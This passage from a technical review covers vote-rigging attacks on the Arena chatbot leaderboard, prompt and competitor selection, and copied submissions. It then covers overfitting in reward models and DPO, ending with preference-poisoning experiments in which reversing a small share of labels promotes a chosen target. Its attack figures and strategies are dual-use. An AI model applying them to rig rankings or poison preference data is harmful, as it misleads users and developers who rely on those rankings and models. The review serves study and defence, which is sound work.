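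In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) worked with Arena's developers to estimate what such an attack would require. (The lead author is not the Huang of the deletion study.) Their simulated attacker recognises the target with 95% accuracy, votes for it whenever it seems to be present, and otherwise leaves without voting. They added the attacker's votes to a record of 1,670,250 real votes from 477,322 users and recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 battles (pairs of anonymous answers shown to a visitor).

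| Target and movement | Votes already on record | False votes | Battles entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental), 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 4th | 47,703 | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| LLaMA-13B, 129th to 128th | 2,443 | 126 | 10,000 |
| LLaMA-13B, 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |

False votes can also lower a model's rank. Casting 557 votes against the leader, a version of ChatGPT-4o, moved it down to second place. Models that already have many votes are the hardest to move. GPT-4o had 77,509 votes, and lowering it from third place to fourth took 3,125 false ones. Moving a model near the bottom of the table took on average about 30% as many false votes as moving one near the top.

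The attacker has to enter far more battles than the number of false votes suggests. If the site draws pairs evenly from 129 models, a given model appears in only about 1.6% of battles, so the attacker skips more than 60 battles for each false vote. The number of battles is therefore a better measure of effort than the number of votes. The skipped battles also make the attack easy to notice, because few honest users look at thousands of answers without judging them.

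The published vote counts also appear too low for the stated accuracy, because they seem to leave out votes cast when the attacker mistakes another model for the target. The target would appear about 3,200 times in 206,000 battles, which is close to the 3,127 votes in the table. But a 5% false-positive rate would also produce roughly 10,000 mistaken votes in the remaining battles. These votes would add noise to other models' scores and give the site several times as many votes to examine.

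Without any defences, the main expense in this simulation would be at most \$440 for one-off preparation. Arena already had some defences, so this figure is not an estimate of what an attack on Arena would cost.

### Why votes between two other models help

An attacker who votes only when the target model appears wastes most battles. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that Arena had grown to more than 190 models, so any one of them would appear in only about 1% of new battles. They propose voting on every pair instead. This works because all the scores are fitted together, which means a vote between two other models can also change the target's score.

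Suppose each pair among A, B and C has played 1,000 games and split them evenly, so their scores are equal. Someone then adds 100 wins for C over B. Relative to the average of the three, C rises by 11 Elo points, B falls by 11, and A stays the same. A is now 11 points ahead of B without playing another game. Adding 100 wins for A over B would have put A 22 points ahead. A vote against a rival is therefore about half as useful to A as a direct win over that rival, and chances to cast one are much easier to find when A has many rivals.

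On a leaderboard with 130 models, the target appears in about 1.5% of battles. If 20 models score slightly above it, at least one of them appears in about 28% of battles. Votes that lower those models' scores make it easier for the target to overtake them, whichever model they face.

A vote can also raise the target indirectly, by raising a model it has often faced. Min and colleagues observe that when comparisons connect the models well, any new vote can influence the target's rank. Many of these effects are tiny, though, and a vote between two models far below the target may barely move it.

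### Simulated voting on every pair

Min and colleagues' simulated voter examines each pair and chooses between a win for either model, a tie and no vote. The choice is whichever would most improve the target's score relative to the model one place above it. They considered several threat models, which differ in whether the attacker:

- has the full record of past votes or only the public scores;
- knows the models' names or has to identify them;
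- knows how the site selects pairs;
- has to compete with new votes from honest users.

An attacker on the live site would be in the harder position each time. An attacker without the vote record can estimate the effect of each choice by applying Elo's update rule to the public scores.

Min and colleagues ran their tests on about 1.7 million historical votes on 129 models. In one demonstration, the target was Microsoft's Phi-3-small-8k-Instruct. About 27,000 ordinary new votes raised it by one place, while rigging votes on every pair raised it by 15 and was more efficient than rigging votes on the target alone. They also say that "hundreds of" rigged votes can improve a model's ranking. That claim doesn't include a number of places, so it isn't evidence that hundreds of votes would produce the 15-place rise.

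Min and colleagues also count "votes" differently from the table above. They include every battle, even those in which a target-only attacker would stay passive, so their figures correspond to the "battles entered" column. Comparing their hundreds of votes with the 696 votes that put Gemini first would greatly understate the advantage of voting on every pair.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues' attacker uses influence functions to pick the vote that most reduces the gap at a particular boundary, such as the one between tenth and eleventh place. After each vote, it checks again which model is on the other side. Moving a model across the boundary took about 74 votes on average over several data sets, compared with 92 for Min and colleagues' method.

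#### Greedy and heuristic voting

Fleisig and colleagues measured how far such votes could move nearly every model on a leaderboard. In their data set of 55 models, they allowed at most 10,000 false votes, about 10% of the number of real ones. Their greedy strategy works much like that of Min and colleagues, recalculating the scores to find the better vote for each random pair. Their heuristic strategy skips the recalculation and votes for the target if it is in the pair, or for the weaker model if it is not.

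| | Greedy | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gain | 20 places | 15 places |
| Models that rose more than 10 places | 23 | 21 |
| Models that could reach the top five | 8 | 15 |

Voting for weaker models works because it takes points from strong models and gives them to weak ones, which narrows the gaps between scores. This alone would leave most models in the same order, but the target then needs a smaller gain from its own votes to pass the models above it.

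The heuristic's better results near the top show that the greedy strategy is not optimal. Taking the best immediate gain at every step does not always lead to the highest final rank. A better strategy might therefore exceed the 20-place result, which comes from one method and one data set.

Gains of two or three places took far fewer votes, often under 2,000. Fleisig and colleagues used a regression to find out why some models were much easier to move than others. The strongest factor was crowding, measured by the number of models no more than 50 Elo points above the target. A 50-point gain may lift a model many places in a crowded part of the table, but none if there is a clear gap above it. The number of places gained therefore depends partly on how closely the models' scores are spaced, and two attacks that each gain 15 places may have moved the score by very different amounts.

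These results assume that the attacker knows which models are present. Fleisig and colleagues tested identification separately and guessed correctly more than 80% of the time for most openly available models, but only 40–50% of the time for proprietary ones, where random guessing would be right 25% of the time. They consider this good enough for the heuristic, but an attacker who is wrong half the time would need more votes than the main results suggest.

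### How the attack grows with the leaderboard

The number of false votes needed for a given shift grows linearly with the size of the leaderboard, consistent with scaling tests by Fleisig and colleagues. False votes made up at most about 10% of the data in their tests, a share that is easier to reach on some leaderboards than others.

They report that Arena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, while the code and search leaderboards each have about 100,000, roughly the size of their data set. Two per cent of the votes, enough for a small gain in many of their tests, would be about 2,000 votes on one of the smaller leaderboards and 100,000 on the text leaderboard. In the record that Huang, Nasr and colleagues used, the average user had cast 3.5 votes. At that rate, it would take about 570 users to cast 2,000 votes and about 29,000 to cast 100,000.

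The target-only attack falls in a similar range when counted in battles. Moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet up one place took battles equal to 1.1% of the votes on record, moving Gemini from second to first took 2.7%, and moving Claude from fifth to first took 12%. The linear rule is less reassuring for a new model, which has few votes of its own even if the leaderboard is huge. Arena also shows new models more often, so an attacker meets the target sooner. Rigging is therefore likely to take the fewest battles just after a release, when a high rank attracts the most publicity.

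All these attacks took place on copies of public data. The Fleisig and Min teams kept their false votes off the live site, and Huang, Nasr and colleagues used a simulation that Arena's developers supplied. The simulations generally count every false vote, whereas a live site can screen voters and discard suspicious votes. The simulations also leave out skewed prompts and added competitors, which can move a model up or down the leaderboard without any false votes.

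Huang, Nasr and colleagues told Arena about the weakness in August 2024, and Min and colleagues did the same in September. In a note printed in the January 2025 paper, Arena said it was not aware of any attempt to manipulate its leaderboard.

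## How honest votes mislead when prompts, pairs or competitors are selected

A leaderboard can mislead even when every voter picks the answer they prefer, because the ranking also depends on which prompts people ask, which models take part and how often each pair is compared. Someone who influences any of these can change a model's rank without rigging votes, and this is harder to detect because each vote is honest.

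### Why a third model can change the order of two others

The Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century, scores an option by how often voters prefer it to the alternatives. With $N$ options, the score of option $a$ is

$$\text{Borda}(a) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \text{ beats } b)$$

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random, a Bradley-Terry fit puts items in the same order as the Borda count. This holds even with hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judge's choice but isn't in the data used for the fit, such as the judge's income or tastes.

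The proof uses the condition that, at the best fit, each item's actual wins equal the wins its score predicts. If all pairs have met equally often, a higher score always predicts more wins, so the item with more actual wins must have the higher score. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) also proves this, and notes that the result may fail if some pairs have met more often than others.

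If the Bradley-Terry model described voters exactly, the stronger of two competitors would be more likely than the weaker one to beat any third, so with enough votes it would rank higher whichever others were included. But when voters disagree or prompts vary, no single set of scores reproduces all the win rates, and the order of two competitors can depend on which others they are compared with.

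Suppose voters compare models A, B and C on two types of prompt. On 70% of prompts, everyone likes B's answer best, then A's, then C's. On the other 30%, everyone likes A's best, then C's, then B's. Each pair gets 100 votes, 70 on the first type of prompt and 30 on the second. Someone then submits an exact copy of C under another name, and each new pair also gets 100 votes.

| | Wins with A, B and C | Wins after adding a copy of C |
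|---|---|---|
| A | 130 of 200 | 230 of 300 |
| B | 140 of 200 | 210 of 300 |
| C | 30 of 200 | 80 of 300 |

Without the copy, the fit puts B 28 Elo points ahead of A. With it, A is 46 points ahead, even though B still wins 70% of its votes against A. The copy helps A because A always beats C, while B loses to C on 30% of prompts. With $m$ models like C, B ranks above A only if B gives the best answer on more than $(m+1)/(m+2)$ of the prompts. That threshold is two thirds for one such model, three quarters for two and 92% for eleven.

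Comparing C more often has the same effect as copying it. If voters compare A and B with C 200 times each instead of 100, the fit again puts A 46 points ahead. Arena's reweighting by pair would undo this, but it wouldn't undo the effect of the copy, because it counts the copy as another model with a full share of the votes.

The choice of judges matters for a similar reason. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions assistant on its customers' preferences. Most customers are well off and would rather read about things other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns from their honest votes to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but harms the poorer ones badly.

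A pairwise comparison records which answer a judge prefers but not by how much. If dropping the grant information helped 80% of users by 1 unit each and hurt the other 20% by 10 units each, the average user would lose 1.2 units, but answers that included the information would still lose 80% of their comparisons with answers that left it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a least-squares fit to numerical ratings of usefulness would recover the average. But such ratings need the common grading standard that pairwise votes are meant to avoid.

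### Choosing the prompts

A voter who knows that a model is good at Hungarian can ask every question in Hungarian and then vote honestly. Unlike a vote rigger, this voter doesn't need to work out which models wrote the answers.

Fleisig and colleagues tested this on the 100,000 Arena votes they had used in their vote-rigging experiment. For each model, they found which of about 40 languages it ranked highest in and added up to 10,000 votes in that language. Models rose by up to 15 places. Reka Core went from 33rd to 18th with Hungarian prompts, Llama 3.1 8B from 38th to 23rd with Croatian, and Phi-3 Medium from 46th to 32nd with Scots. Adding as few as 500 prompts changed some ranks.

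These gains probably overstate what a real campaign could achieve, because the added votes were copies of existing ones. A language could qualify with only 20 votes, and adding 10,000 would then mean copying each about 500 times, so one lucky win could become about 500. Choosing the best of 40 languages for each model makes such luck more likely. Fleisig and colleagues' regression on their results supports this concern, since its strongest factor was the number of votes in the model's best language, and models with fewer votes there gained more places.

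New prompts would not repeat the luck of earlier ones, but they can still shift a model's score if they are concentrated in one language. Suppose a model wins half its votes overall and 70% of those in Hungarian, and a campaign then adds 10% more votes, all in Hungarian. Its overall win rate rises to 51.8%, a gain of about 13 Elo points if we treat the other models as one fixed opponent. Even if the model won every added vote, it would gain only about 32 points. Rivals that are bad at Hungarian would lose points at the same time, so the gap to them could change by more. Even a small shift can move a model several places when scores are close together.

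Fleisig and colleagues also split the prompts by whether they involved complexity, creativity, domain knowledge or mathematics, using labels that Arena had already attached. Models rose by up to 14 places under this split. Four yes-or-no labels produce at most 16 groups, so the average group has over 6,000 votes. Luck should therefore matter much less than in a language with 20 votes, which makes the 14-place rise better evidence that prompt selection works. A site would also find extra creative prompts harder to notice than a sudden increase in prompts in Scots.

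A campaign like this could happen without anyone intending to manipulate the ranking. If a company with many customers in one country encourages them to try an arena, their prompts will favour models that are good at the local language.

### Weighting groups of prompts equally

One defence is to sort the prompts into groups and give each group a fixed share of the total weight. Extra Hungarian votes would then make the Hungarian results more precise without increasing their weight in the overall score. Fleisig and colleagues suggest giving every group an equal share.

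Equal shares make some votes far more influential than others, as Arena's weights for rarely shown pairs do. If one group has 50,000 votes and another has 20, each vote in the small group counts 2,500 times as much. A few careless or false votes there could move the overall ranking, so this defence against skewed prompts would make vote rigging easier. An operator could reduce the risk by merging small groups or requiring a minimum number of votes before a group counts.

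Equal shares also change what the ranking measures. A leaderboard that weights 40 languages equally gives English 2.5% of the total, which suits a buyer who needs a model for all 40 but not one whose customers mostly write in English. Fixed shares based on expected use would serve the second buyer better, but someone, usually the operator, has to decide whose use counts, and developers have a commercial interest in that decision. Publishing the groups and their shares before collecting the votes would at least prevent anyone from choosing them to suit a known result.

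No list of groups can cover every possible skew. Even if a site balances languages, a voter can skew the scores by writing English prompts about subjects in which one model excels. Fleisig and colleagues offer a theoretical proposal that replaces fixed groups with a measure of how similar two prompts and their answers are, so that each additional similar comparison counts for less. They note that measuring similarity may take a lot of computation. The operator would still have to decide what counts as similar.

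### Adding competitors

As the example with a copy of C shows, adding a competitor can help a model that reliably beats it. To measure this effect on Arena data, Fleisig and colleagues searched for the model whose copies would help each target model most, then added up to ten copies with the same results as the original. The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to 4th, but most were between one and seven.

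When favourable prompts were added as well, the largest gain was 45 places in a 55-model table, but only nine models rose more than ten places. Like the language test, the combined test copied existing votes, so it has the same problem with luck.

Ten copies of an average model bring in about 36,000 votes, many more than the 10,000 that Fleisig and colleagues allowed in their other tests. Honest visitors to a live site would provide these votes for free, but collecting them would take time. Whoever added the copies would also need permission to submit them. They could resubmit an openly available model under a new name, but to copy a rival's private model they would have to pass its answers through another service. Fleisig and colleagues suggest refusing many similar submissions at once and using harmonic weighting, a scoring rule that gives less weight to wins by low-ranked models.

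Existing leaderboards already contain families of similar models. Fleisig and colleagues refitted their data with one family left out at a time and compared the order of the remaining models. Including a family moved some models by one to four places. Claude models had the largest effect, probably because the strongest of them had been in 14,000 battles, more than any other model. Deleting the same number of battles at random reproduced some of the movement, but not all. Ordinary product releases therefore change the order of other companies' models, though by much less than ten deliberately chosen copies do.

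### Why identical copies help even when voters agree

A developer can also submit copies of its own model and hope that one scores higher by chance. This works even if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right and all voters share the same tastes, because a finite number of votes always leaves some random error in each score.

If a model has 2,500 votes against evenly matched opponents, its score has a standard error of about 7 Elo points. If the developer submits two identical copies and each gets 2,500 votes, the higher score is on average about 4 points above the model's true strength. With five copies, the highest is on average about 8 points above it. Hays and colleagues note that, when they wrote, the leader on Arena beat the 20th-ranked model only 58% of the time, which is a lead of 56 points, so a few points of luck can move a model several places.

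They call this the lottery-ticket effect. A copy also has a second effect, because it is a new competitor that changes the other models' records and can raise or lower the developer's chance of winning. Their main theorem gives conditions under which the extra ticket outweighs any harm from the new competitor:

- The model must have a real chance of topping some ranking the developer cares about, such as the ranking of open models.
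- There must also be a real chance that none of the developer's models tops it.
- The leaderboard must have enough models, and enough votes per pair, that one newcomer barely disturbs the other scores.

When models are close in quality, a developer can greatly improve its chance of ranking first by submitting several copies of its model. If ten developers each submit one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them submits five copies instead, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or about 36%.

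Hays and colleagues estimated how much copies would help on real leaderboards by simulating new votes, treating Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the true strengths. On the Expert, Multi-turn and Coding leaderboards, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair, one extra copy raised the best rank of some models by about eight places on average. Copies helped much less on the main text leaderboard, which had more votes per pair, and hardly at all for the very best and worst models, whose scores are more spread out.

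Some evidence also comes from the live site. According to Hays and colleagues, Singh and colleagues submitted identical copies of models to Arena for *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), and one copy ranked several places above the other. The copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so a reader who treated overlapping models as tied would not have been misled. But Hays and colleagues say Arena did not allow ties in its ranks when they wrote.

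### Asking developers to rank their own models

A site can't easily detect copies, because a developer can make small changes to each one. Hays and colleagues propose a mechanism called You-Rank-We-Rank that doesn't need to. Each developer submits a ranking of its own models before the votes come in. The site fits the scores as usual, then caps each model's score at the lowest score of any model its developer ranked above it.

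Suppose a developer submits two identical copies, and the votes give one a score of 1308 and the other 1296. If the developer ranked the 1308 copy first, both scores stand. If it ranked the 1296 copy first, the other copy's score is lowered to 1296. In both cases, the developer's best score is that of the copy it ranked first. Because it can't know in advance which copy will score higher, submitting the second copy gives it no extra chance of a high score.

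The new-competitor effect remains, so the guarantee is approximate. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, with enough models and enough votes per pair, a developer that submits one copy of each distinct model is at most $\varepsilon$ worse off than with any other number of copies. A developer's utility in this theorem is the share of rankings it tops, weighted by how much it values each. The bound on the gain from copies shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the number of votes per pair. In the simulations based on Arena's scores, the average gain from copies was close to zero, although a few models still rose by up to about two places.

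If developers rank their models correctly, the adjustment can't increase the largest error in the scores. In the simulations, it also brought the overall ranking closer to the true one, often by dozens of swaps between neighbouring models. This advantage disappeared only when the developers' rankings had about as many wrongly ordered pairs as there were models.

But developers may have a reason to rank their models dishonestly. Suppose a company's private model is slightly better than its open one, but only the open one could lead its category. If the company truthfully ranks the private model first, an unlucky score for that model will lower the open one's score too. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the adjustment separately within each category, which removes this incentive but can put the same two models in different orders on different lists. They also suggest ignoring the developer's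 ranking once two models' confidence intervals no longer overlap, which gives the right order with enough votes even if the developer's ranking is wrong.

The mechanism has a more serious weakness on a live leaderboard, where developers can add models at any time. A company could submit a copy, wait for its score, then submit another copy ranked above it, and repeat this until one does well. Hays and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it to future work. The adjustment also depends on identifying which models belong to the same company, so someone who submits copies under several names would escape it.

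The guarantee also assumes that all voters share one set of Bradley-Terry preferences. If A's developer in the example with A, B and C also owned C and its copy, and ranked A first, the mechanism might lower the copies' scores but would leave A 46 points ahead of B.

### Private testing and unequal exposure

Arena lets developers test variants privately, which resembles submitting copies, except that the unsuccessful variants never appear on the leaderboard. If a developer tests ten equally good variants with 2,500 votes each, the highest private score will be about 11 Elo points too high on average.

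Whether private testing inflates the public ranking depends on which votes count. Hays and colleagues argue that a developer can't benefit from luck in private testing if the site ignores the private votes and collects new ones after the release. They also recommend private tests to developers who want to rank their own models, since comparing a few variants takes far fewer votes than ranking a whole leaderboard.

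New votes remove the advantage of luck, but a company that tests ten variants can still release the one that Arena's visitors like best, because variants usually differ. That variant's score would be accurate, but the ranking would compare one company's best of ten attempts with another's only attempt. If the variant is better only in ways that appeal to Arena's visitors, such as tone or length, its rank will be a weaker guide to how useful it is elsewhere.

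In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues argue that Arena's practices favoured some companies over others. According to Fleisig and colleagues, the paper objects to private testing that gives companies unequal access to data, to unequal sampling of models, and to the silent removal of models from the site. Arena published a response, and Fleisig and colleagues say the extent of these concerns is debated.

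These objections describe real mechanisms, though the size of their effects is disputed. When a site shows one company's models more often, that company can learn more about what visitors ask and prefer, which may help it train its next model. Extra votes also make a model's public score more precise, which isn't always an advantage because it reduces the chance of a lucky high rank as well as an unlucky low one. Adding or removing a model can also reorder the others.

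Reweighting the votes can't supply the conversations that a less visible company never saw. Publishing each company's number of private variants and sampling rate would let outsiders check how large the differences between companies are.

### Choosing the pairs

If the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right and every result is honest, could someone still make the scores less accurate just by adding comparisons between certain pairs?

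*Top-K ranking with a monotone adversary* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies honest comparisons of selected pairs. In its model, each pair of $n$ items first enters the comparison graph with probability $p$. An adversary then sees the graph and adds any pairs it chooses. Each pair in the final graph is compared honestly and independently $L$ times. The adversary is "monotone" because it can only add true information. In several other statistical problems, such additions still break methods that work well on uniform samples.

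The concern arises because adding a link to a graph can shrink its spectral gap, a measure of how well connected the graph is, as Lee, Makur and Singh (2026) show in *Entrywise Error Bounds for Spectral Ranking with Semi-Random Adversaries*. They analyse Rank Centrality, an alternative to the maximum-likelihood fit that uses a random walk between items. The walk favours moves to items that beat the current one, and each item's score is the share of time the walk spends there. If two groups of items are compared mostly within each group, the walk rarely crosses between them.

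Suppose four equally strong items are compared in a ring, A–B–D–C–A, with 100 comparisons between each pair of neighbours. Raising A–B and C–D to 900 comparisons each lowers the normalised spectral gap, which divides by the number of comparisons per item, from 1 to 0.2. But the extra comparisons don't change how precisely a maximum-likelihood fit places A and B relative to C and D. The 200 comparisons linking the two pairs are still there, and the standard error of the difference between the pairs' average scores stays at 25 Elo points.

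Such an imbalance can arise unintentionally. Lee and colleagues give the example of a database that expands after its original items have already been compared with each other many times, so those items have far more comparisons among themselves. They proved that Rank Centrality keeps the accuracy of uniform sampling if the spectral gap stays above a fixed level and each item's opponents are not sampled too unevenly.

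#### Reweighting and its guarantee

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to give each pair a weight between 0 and 1 before fitting the scores. Their algorithm limits the total weight on each item and, within that limit, looks for the weights that make the comparison graph as well connected as possible. It uses only the list of compared pairs, not the results, and takes little more time than reading the list.

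Let $\kappa$ be $e$ raised to the difference between the highest and lowest true scores. Suppose that $np \geq C_1 \ln n$ and $npL \geq C_2\,\kappa^4 \ln^3 n$ for large enough constants $C_1$ and $C_2$. Then, with probability at least $1 - n^{-10}$, no score is off by more than

$$C_3\,\kappa \sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n p L}}$$

where $npL$ is roughly the number of comparisons each item would have had without the adversary. This matches the best possible rate for uniform sampling, apart from logarithmic factors in some cases. The assumptions are demanding, though. If the best of 300 models leads the worst by 400 Elo points, $\kappa$ is 10 and $\kappa^4 \ln^3 n$ is about 1.9 million comparisons per model, before multiplying by the unknown constant.

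Lee and colleagues adapted the reweighting to Rank Centrality and showed that it restores the accuracy of uniform sampling when the graph is dense enough. Neither result shows that an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit needs reweighting. Yang and colleagues left that question open and gave an example, with items sampled in clusters, in which the ordinary fit did well without it.

#### The ordinary fit turns out to be safe

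*Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs* (Yang and Ma, 2026) proves that neither method needs reweighting. It measures connectivity by $\lambda$, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the comparison graph's matrix with each link weighted by its number of comparisons. Adding comparisons can lower the normalised gap but never $\lambda$. In the ring, $\lambda$ stays at 200.

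If $\lambda \geq C\kappa^2 \ln n$, then with probability at least $1 - Cn^{-10}$ no score is off by more than

$$C'\,\kappa\,\frac{(\ln n)^{3/2}}{\sqrt{\lambda}}$$

where $C$ and $C'$ are constants. The guarantee holds even if the adversary sees the first results before choosing which pairs to add, as long as the results of the added comparisons are honest.

The $\kappa^2$ in the condition makes it much easier to satisfy than the earlier one, but the bound on the error is larger by a factor of $\ln n$, or about 5.7 for 300 models. With $\kappa = 10$ and 10,000 comparisons per model spread evenly, the bound is 237 Elo points times the constant, while the usual standard error would be about 3.5. The theorem therefore describes how errors scale but can't serve as an error bar. Adding comparisons can't worsen the bound, though the actual error in a particular data set may rise by chance.

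These guarantees all assume that one set of Bradley-Terry scores explains every result. In the example with A, B and C, the extra votes against C were honest and made the graph better connected, but they reversed the order of A and B. Arena therefore has a good reason to weight pairs equally, even though an ordinary fit doesn't need equal weights for statistical accuracy. Without them, if tastes or prompts vary, whoever controls the sampling could choose which of two models ranks higher.

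## Repeated, unbalanced and poisoned data in reward-model training

Each comparison used to train a reward model also affects the scores of similar responses. A simplified reward model shows how far one judgement can spread. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, $r(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ lists the features and $w$ their weights. An annotator prefers A to B, a result to which the model gave probability $p$. One training step of size $\eta$ then changes the reward of any response $x$ by

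$$\Delta r(x) = \eta\,(1 - p)\,[\phi(A) - \phi(B)] \cdot \phi(x)$$

The change is largest for responses that share the features separating A from B. If A and B differ only in that A mentions a brand, the step raises the reward of every response that mentions the brand, including those on subjects no annotator has seen. A neural network also learns the features, but a small training step affects other responses in much the same way.

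Most responses appear in only one comparison, but because judgements spread in this way, repetition doesn't require exact copies. If the brand wins in a thousand different pairs, they all push the weights in the same direction.

### Why extra passes over the data can make a reward model worse

The InstructGPT team found that even a single pass over its data could make a reward model overfit. In the next stage of training, a language model trained on a learned reward first improves by the true standard, then gets worse as it moves further from its starting point. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) traces both problems to unbalanced data, in which a few comparisons are common and most are rare.

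Their example has three options with true scores of 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare options 1 and 2 a thousand times, but options 1 and 3 only once. The thousand comparisons give an estimate of the score gap between options 1 and 2 with a standard error of about 0.07. Option 3 has a 27% chance of winning its only comparison. If it wins, the maximum-likelihood fit puts its score infinitely far above option 1's, as it would for any option that won all its comparisons. A language model trained to maximise these scores without constraint would then always choose option 3, even though its true score is 0.

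Collecting more data doesn't necessarily help. Zhu and colleagues prove that for any number of comparisons $n$ above 500, there is a three-option problem in which the fit fails like this with a probability of at least 9%. Each of the $n$ draws has a 1-in-$n$ chance of selecting the rare pair, so the pair comes up exactly once about 37% of the time. The rare option wins a single comparison 27% of the time, so the chance of both happening is just under 10%. With many rare options, failure is almost certain. If ten options each meet option 1 once, the chance that at least one of them wins is 96%.

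Training can't reach an infinite score in finite time, so the damage depends on how long training lasts. After one small step from equal scores, each option's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. Option 1 has about 461 more wins than losses, while option 3 has one more win than losses, so option 1 ranks first even though it lost to option 3.

With further passes, options 1 and 2 soon settle about one unit apart, but option 3's only comparison keeps pushing its score up because the fit never predicts that win with complete certainty. If each comparison can move a score by at most 0.001 per pass, option 3 overtakes option 1 after about 600 passes and keeps rising. Real reward models overfit after one or two passes, so the example explains why extra passes distort the scores but not how quickly. Large networks can memorise individual comparisons much faster.

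Copying the comparisons in a one-sided pair makes no difference in a full maximum-likelihood fit, but it does when training stops early. After a single small step, a thousand copies have a thousand times the effect of one. Training for only one pass therefore protects a reward model from rare errors, but not from repeated ones.

### Replacing hard labels with the model's own predictions

One way to rely less on rare comparisons is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from every score, so that rarely compared options score lower relative to others. This is difficult with a neural network because its uncertainty is hard to estimate. The method's guarantee also requires bounded scores.

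Iterative data smoothing, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, changes the labels instead. Each comparison starts with a label of 1 for the preferred response. After every pass, the program moves the label part of the way towards the model's current prediction $p$:

$$y_{\text{new}} = (1 - \gamma)\,y + \gamma\,p$$

In the experiments with neural networks, $\gamma$ was 0.7. If the model gives the preferred response a 60% chance, the label falls from 1 to 0.72, and to 0.64 after another pass if the prediction stays the same. The method has to balance how fast the labels change against how fast the scores change. For a common pair, the scores should reach the observed win rate before the labels have moved much. For a rare pair, the label should drift towards the model's initial guess of 50% before the comparison has much effect.

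For a plain table of scores that starts at zero, it is possible to work out where the process ends. With small steps, the scores settle exactly where a squared penalty of strength $\lambda = \gamma/\eta$ would put them, where $\eta$ is the step size per comparison in each pass. Smoothing is therefore a form of regularisation in this case. If $\gamma = \eta$, a single win produces a lead of 0.67 units instead of an infinite one. (Zhu and colleagues' own theorem has every gap eventually return to zero, because it uses one shared label for a pair's wins and losses. Their algorithm gives each comparison its own label, which leads to the penalised scores.)

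The first test of the method used simulated problems with 10 and 20 options and 60 comparisons. The ordinary fit and the uncertainty-adjusted fit both got worse with further passes, while smoothing kept improving until it converged. The test used only one random sample of comparisons, and the result depends heavily on the sample.

The larger test used reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. A separate reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the labels and served as the ground truth. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, but with smoothing the test loss continued to fall. When a language model was trained on the ordinary reward, its true reward started to fall within a few thousand steps, while the true reward of one trained on the smoothed reward kept rising.

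These models were small even for 2024, and the simulated labels followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the errors were random. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that bias in human preferences may also contribute to the two problems. Smoothing weakens rare judgements whether they are mistaken or correct. A false judgement that an attacker has copied a thousand times keeps most of its influence because it looks well supported.

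### Unbounded margins in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. For a preferred response A and a rejected response B, let $h$ measure how far training has shifted the odds between them:

$$h = \ln\frac{\pi(A)}{\mu(A)} - \ln\frac{\pi(B)}{\mu(B)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability of a response under the new model and $\mu$ is its probability under the original one. DPO's loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-\beta h})$, the Bradley-Terry loss with $\beta h$ as the lead. A larger constant $\beta$ is supposed to keep the new model closer to the original.

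If annotators prefer A to B with frequency $p$, the best-fitting shift in the log-odds of A over B is $\ln[p/(1-p)]/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $p = 0.75$, the shift is 11, which multiplies the odds by 59,000. At $p = 0.99$ the factor is about $10^{20}$. When $p = 1$ the shift is infinite, and the probability of B should fall to zero however large $\beta$ is. Most pairs in a preference data set have only one judgement, so their observed frequency is 1 even if annotators would disagree.

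Azar and colleagues described this problem in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2023). They argued that training a separate reward model usually avoids it because the reward model fits the comparisons imperfectly, which keeps the rewards finite. Their alternative, called identity preference optimisation, uses the loss

$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

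This gives every comparison a finite target. The constant $\tau$ plays the same role as $\beta$ in DPO. With $\tau = 0.1$, a unanimous preference shifts the odds by a factor of $e^5$, or 148, and a 75% preference by a factor of 12. Copying a comparison no longer raises its target, but it increases that comparison's effect on the weights it shares with other comparisons. The bound applies equally to honest and false judgements, so a model can still learn the false ones.

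### Experiments with false preferences

Preference poisoning exploits the way a comparison also affects the scores of similar responses. The main experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are small and old by current standards. They show what false comparisons can do, but we can't use them to judge how vulnerable a current commercial model is.

#### Reversing labels

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, studied an attacker who can reverse some of the stored preferences but cannot change the responses. The attacker might work as an annotator, pay other annotators or control their accounts, and wants to raise or lower the reward of a chosen item. In tests of raising a reward, the researchers targeted the item that a reward model trained on clean data had scored lowest. They measured success by how often the target outscored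 other items.

| Task | Labels reversed | Success in promoting the target |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of chatbot answers | 0.3% | 100% |
| Product reviews, neural network | 1% | 60–70% |
| Product reviews, neural network | 5% | 100% |
| Product reviews, linear model | 10% | 100% |
| Simulated robot (Hopper) | 10% | about 90% |
| Simulated robots (Reacher, Walker2D) | 10% | just over 50% |
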